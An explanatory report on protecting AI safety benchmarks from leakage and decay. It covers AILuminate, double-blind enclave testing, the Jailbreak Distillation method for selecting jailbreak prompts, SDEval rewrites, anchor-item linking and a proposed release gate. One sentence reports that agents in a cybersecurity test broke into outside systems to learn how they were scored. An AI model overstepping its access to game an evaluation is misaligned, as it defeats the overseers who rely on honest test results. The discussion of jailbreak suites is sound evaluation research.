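MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops AI benchmarks with companies and academics, combines secrecy with rotation in its safety benchmark, AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 kinds of hazard with 24,000 prompts. MLCommons drew 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 official ones at random from the same pool. Developers can ask for the practice set, and anyone can read a tenth of it. MLCommons grades models on the official set, which it keeps confidential. It also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting.

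Because the two sets differ only by chance, a model should fail about equally often on both. For a model that fails 1 percent of prompts, a difference of more than about a quarter of a percentage point would suggest tuning to the practice set. But the companies that wrote the prompts could submit variants of one idea. If the draw put some variants in each set, training on the practice prompts would help with the official ones too, and the difference would understate the tuning. Assigning all variants of an idea to the same set would prevent this.

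MLCommons also keeps the judge secret. A developer who had the judge could use it to block every reply it would mark as a failure, and get a perfect score even if the model was not perfectly safe.

Most AILuminate grades depend on the ratio of the model's failure rate to that of a reference system. A ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good", and a ratio of 3 or more earns "Poor". The reference is the worse-scoring of the two best small open models. Using a ratio helps with comparability because harder prompts or a harsh judge should raise both failure rates. But the reference changes as small models improve. An unchanged chatbot that fails 1.2 percent of prompts would drop from "Good" to "Poor" if the reference's failure rate fell from 1.2 to 0.4 percent. Only the top grade, "Excellent", has a fixed threshold, at 0.1 percent.

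MLCommons (2026) expects AILuminate to degrade and is building a system to renew it. The system will replace a prompt when measurements show a problem, such as nearly every model passing it or the prompt no longer distinguishing between models. After each change, it will recalculate how well the suite covers the hazards and order new prompts to fill the gaps. MLCommons planned to build the first working parts during 2026.

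As of June 2026, MLCommons offered the safety benchmark in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi in development. Its separate jailbreak benchmark was still a draft. The safety benchmark leaves out expert attackers, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that an expert who adapted to a particular model would succeed far more often. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

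MLCommons reports that AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks, while the median of 26 benchmarks was 5. These scores reflect precautions against known problems and do not measure actual decay. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), which presents BenchRisk, says that testing the framework's longevity estimates would require more high-scoring benchmarks.

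### Hiding the prompts from the company under test

A test set kept secret from the public can still reach the developer. As OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains, an outside tester who queries a company's hosted model sends the company the test. Testers have relied on contracts and promises not to keep records. They could avoid the problem by running the model themselves, but companies rarely hand over a valuable model.

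*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a trial in which neither the developer nor the testers had to reveal confidential material to each other. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested on unreleased AILuminate prompts and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested on its own prompts. The model ran on the prompts inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. OpenMined, a nonprofit, provided software that ran the test only after both sides had approved the code.

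MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the limits of a trial in which AVERI could not inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the report meant to prove what the enclave had run. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent. Encryption was expected to add less than 5 percent to the computing cost, and most of the expense was for legal agreements and code review. The trial used a small model on a single chip, and nobody published the model's safety score.

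The trial shows that outside bodies can keep prompts from a developer while relying less on promises. Keeping the prompts secret does not stop the model from recognising a test, and some testing arrangements may make recognition easier. MLCommons normally sends its prompts through channels that providers have approved, because thousands of harmful requests would otherwise set off the providers' abuse detectors. Using these channels also lets providers identify which requests are tests.

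### How Jailbreak Distillation builds a suite

Secrecy does not produce new prompts, and people write them slowly. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, designed a pipeline that builds a new suite each time someone reruns it:

1. It starts with seed goals, short statements of the harmful behaviour that a prompt should bring out. Zhang and colleagues used 200 from HarmBench.
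2. Existing attack programs turn each goal into many prompts, using four small open models as development models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 7B. The results form the candidate pool.
3. The pipeline tries the candidates on all four models and counts how many models each prompt defeats.
4. A selection algorithm uses these counts to choose 500 prompts. The suite is then fixed, so every model faces the same test.

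The researchers compared three selection algorithms with random choice. RankBySuccess takes the prompts that defeated the most development models. BestPerGoal goes through the goals in turn and picks the prompt that defeats the most models not yet beaten on that goal. CombinedSelection takes the most successful prompt for each goal, then fills the remaining places as RankBySuccess does.

The next table gives results for single-message prompts on ten models that were not used to build the suite. Two models count as distinguishable if the 95 percent intervals for their attack success rates do not overlap.

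| Suite | Average attack success rate | Distinguishable pairs of models | Goals included |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.4% | 75.6% | 100% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| RankBySuccess | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| BestPerGoal | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| CombinedSelection | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

Selection accounts for much of the success, since the random suite came from the same pool. But when most prompts defeat most models, the models' scores bunch together, and RankBySuccess also drops more than a fifth of the goals. BestPerGoal looks like the better choice for a release gate because it keeps every goal and distinguishes models almost as well as random selection.

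In a wider test of the RankBySuccess suite, all 13 held-out models failed more than 60 percent of the prompts. They included larger and newer relatives of the development models, models from unrelated families, specialised medical and coding models, and OpenAI's o1. Ten of the 13 failed more often than the development models did on average. A library could not apply its 2 percent mark to such a suite, and would have to set a new one by running a chatbot whose safety it already knew.

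Zhang and colleagues also rebuilt the suite without any of its original prompts. The old and new versions ranked the ten models almost identically, disagreeing on only four of 45 pairs. This suggests that a refreshed suite can still compare models reliably, but a gate with a fixed pass mark also needs stable failure rates.

### Blind spots in the selected prompts

A prompt that defeats none of the development models is unlikely to be selected, even if it would defeat the next model. If the library used four old chatbots that could not read images to select prompts, its new suite would contain no photographed pages.

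Zhang and colleagues looked for a related bias by removing the Llama models, and then the Gemma model, from the development set. The scores of other models in those families hardly changed, so the suite does not seem to single out relatives of the development models. The check cannot reveal weaknesses that all four development models lack.

One result suggests that such weaknesses might matter. Among the ten models in the main experiment, a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that acts on the model's internal states, failed only 7 percent of the prompts. It was not among the 13 models in the wider test, so the finding that every held-out model failed more than 60 percent does not cover it. The defence may work that well, or the model may have other weaknesses that the suite misses because none of the development models had this defence. An attacker who adapted to this model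 could help settle the question, but rerunning the pipeline with the same four models could not.

Rerunning also leaves the 200 goals unchanged, so the new attacks cover the same subjects. The library could reduce these problems by adding new goals, using some development models with unusual defences and filling part of each suite with random candidates. It would probably need stronger development models too. Hofer and colleagues found that injection attacks developed on small open models did not carry over to GPT-5, and the strongest models in Zhang's experiments were from the GPT-4o and o1 generation.

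### Rewriting old items with SDEval

It takes less work to alter the prompts a suite already has. *SDEval* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does this for tests that combine text and images. It rewords the text, edits or regenerates the image, or moves content from one to the other. Another model checks that the new item keeps the meaning of the old one.

The table shows the share of safe responses on VLSBench, an image-and-text safety test from 2024, before and after SDEval rewrote it.

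| Model | Original items | Rewritten items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 52.8% |
| o3 | 59.4% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.3% | 44.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 6.6% | 3.3% |

All 17 models did worse on the rewritten items. Wang, Tian and colleagues take this as a sign that models had memorised leaked answers, but the rewrites also made the items harder. They used the two kinds of rewriting that had affected scores most in earlier trials, and one of them was an existing jailbreak technique. LLaVA 1.5 dates from 2023, before VLSBench existed, so it cannot have trained on the finished test, yet its share of safe responses fell by half. The extra difficulty must therefore explain at least part of the drop, and the experiment cannot show how much leakage contributed.

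SDEval can produce any number of variants and works with images, which the published Jailbreak Distillation experiments do not cover. But the *LeakScale* experiment showed that rewording protects poorly against leaks, so SDEval is more useful for testing whether a model's good behaviour survives small changes than for replacing items the model has learned.

### Linking versions with anchor items

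Examination boards face the same trade-off, because they write new questions every year and still need comparable scores. They repeat some old questions, called anchor items, and use them to work out how hard the new ones are. The usual statistical tool is item response theory, which MLCommons plans to use for AILuminate. In its simplest form,

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the chatbot's resistance to attack and b is the prompt's difficulty. The odds of passing, meaning the chance of a pass divided by the chance of a failure, are then e^(θ − b). Harder prompts therefore divide every chatbot's odds by the same number.

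Suppose the library keeps 200 old prompts as anchors and adds 200 new ones. For simplicity, all the anchors are equally difficult, and so are the new prompts.

| | Anchors | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's chatbot | 90% passed (odds of 9 to 1) | Not tested |
| This year's chatbot | 95% passed (19 to 1) | 90% passed (9 to 1) |

This year's chatbot had odds of passing of 19 to 1 on the anchors and 9 to 1 on the new prompts, so switching to the new prompts divided its odds by about 2.1. Dividing last year's odds of 9 to 1 by the same number gives about 4.3 to 1, which means last year's chatbot would have passed about 81 percent of the new prompts. The raw pass rates, 90 percent in both years, would show no progress, but on the linked scale the pass rate on the new prompts rose from 81 to 90 percent.

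Now suppose the anchors had leaked, and this year's chatbot passed 99 percent of them because it had learned them. Its odds of passing would be 99 to 1 on the anchors and 9 to 1 on the new prompts, so the new prompts would seem to divide the odds by 11. The same calculation would give last year's chatbot a pass rate of 45 percent on the new prompts, and the library would conclude that the rate had doubled, from 45 to 90 percent. Leaked anchors make new prompts look harder than they are, which exaggerates the improvement in this year's chatbot.

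Testers can find a few leaked anchors by looking for prompts that have become much easier than the rest, but comparing anchors with one another won't reveal a leak that affected them all equally. AI developers, unlike examination boards, can check for this by storing last year's chatbot and giving it the new prompts. If it passes 81 percent when testers had predicted 45 percent from the anchors, the anchors have probably leaked. A stored model is also a better link than any anchor, since nobody can tune it to prompts written after it was frozen. Anchors are most useful when an old model is no longer available.

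Even sound anchors give only a rough link at this size. If all the results are independent, the 95 percent interval around the 81 percent estimate runs from about 63 to 91 percent. Very easy anchors are worse, because if a chatbot passes every one, its odds of passing have no finite estimate.

The formula also assumes that resistance is a single quantity and that prompts keep the same order of difficulty for every chatbot. A repair that helps only with Spanish requests breaks these assumptions, as does a defence such as circuit breakers if it stops only some kinds of attack. The library can reduce the problem by choosing anchors from every language and attack family and linking each group separately, though each link would then use fewer prompts.

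### A proposed release gate

The library can avoid much of this linking by having several sets written at once. Suppose it pays an outside custodian to write 5,000 prompts, each based on a separate idea, and seal them. Ten sets of 500, drawn at random, would differ only by chance, so the library could compare their results directly. The prompts would still become outdated together, and after a year or two the custodian would have to write another pool and link it to the first using a stored chatbot.

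The gate proposed below uses such a pool. AILuminate and OpenAI's tests contain parts of the design, but the whole design is untested.

1. **Old failures.** The developer reruns every prompt that an earlier chatbot failed. A new failure on any of them can block the release. A clean run only lets the chatbot go on to the next step, and the library never cites it as evidence of safety.
2. **A fresh set.** The custodian draws 500 unused prompts and runs them once, for this release decision only. The chatbot passes if it fails no more than four.
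3. **Limited feedback.** Before the decision, the developer learns only whether the chatbot passed. Afterwards the custodian splits the set at random, gives one half to the developer with the transcripts and keeps the other half sealed. The developer never learns how the chatbot did on individual sealed prompts.
4. **Retirement.** A written rule decides when a prompt leaves the sealed stock. Reasons might be that someone on the tuning team has seen it, that every model has passed it at three decisions in a row, or that the policy behind it has changed.

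With these numbers, a chatbot that fails 2 percent of such prompts would pass the fresh set about 3 percent of the time, and one that fails 0.5 percent would pass 89 percent of the time. But if a developer submitted the first chatbot for ten separate decisions, it would have about a 25 percent chance of passing at least once. The custodian should therefore limit the number of attempts in advance and publish how many were made with each pass.

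The limit on feedback follows the same principle as the Ladder, which reveals only clear improvements. Splitting the set also lets the library measure a later chatbot's tuning gap. The sealed half can serve as anchors as long as it stays sealed.

The retirement rule has to apply equally to prompts the chatbot passed and prompts it failed. Otherwise a developer could challenge only the failures, and the pass rate would rise as the custodian removed them. Whenever the custodian removes a faulty prompt, they should recalculate earlier scores without it.

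The gate also needs harmless questions and a separate test with adaptive attackers. The custodian should keep the prompts and the judge on computers that the chatbot cannot reach, because agents in one cybersecurity test seem to have broken into outside systems mainly to learn how the test was scored.

### Cost, secrecy and outside scrutiny

Writing 500 good prompts takes much more work than running them, and a company may release several models a year. Developers could share this work. AILuminate's official half alone contains enough prompts for 24 sets of 500, and a common body could use one stock of prompts to test many companies' models. This works only for fairly common failures, because ruling out very rare ones would take far too many prompts.

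A more serious objection to keeping prompts secret is that outsiders cannot correct mistakes in them. OpenAI found many broken tasks in the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, and a hidden suite could have similar faults for years. A developer whose model fails the gate because of a bad judge also needs a way to appeal.

Publishing everything except the live prompts is part of the answer. MLCommons wants to keep its prompts private but open its methods, decisions and rules for retiring prompts to inspection. The custodian could also publish each set once all of it has been retired, as ArxivRoll does. A second independent body could be allowed to read the live prompts, regrade a sample of replies, and hear appeals without showing the developer the sealed half.

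In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues propose running audits in protected hardware, so that users can verify that they are using the model that passed without seeing the test or the model's weights. People would still have to judge whether the questions were any good. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) suggests publishing test sets in a form that models can answer but cannot learn from. This would prevent accidental training on the test, but developers who could read the prompts could still write similar ones to train on.

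Someone also has to publish the results. In the Google trial, AVERI reported its findings to the company confidentially, which protected the prompts but gave the public no information about the model's safety. MINT Research notes that an Illinois law will require the largest developers to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries. For the proposed gate, a useful summary would give the number of prompts, failures and attempts, which the custodian could release without revealing any prompts.

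### Training on failures

Developers may object that hiding failures makes models less safe, because models improve by training on them. He et al. made models much more resistant by training them on a varied collection of attacks, and a developer who ignored known failures would be negligent.

The developer may train on the old failures, the half of each used set that it receives, and anything its own red team finds, but it cannot then use the same prompts as evidence that the training worked. If a chatbot fails 20 of the 500 fresh prompts, the developer will receive about ten of those failures. A repair that generalises from them should also fix many of the other ten or so, which the developer has not seen.

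Withholding the other half is harder to defend if it reveals a dangerous failure. The custodian might find that the chatbot gives a reader's home address to anyone who asks in a certain way. It should tell the developer at once, then release the whole half and draw a new set for the next decision. If it removed only the failures from the sealed half, the remaining prompts would be ones that this chatbot happened to pass, which would make them misleading as anchors. Releasing the whole half would remove 250 sealed prompts from the library, a small loss compared with leaving the leak unfixed.
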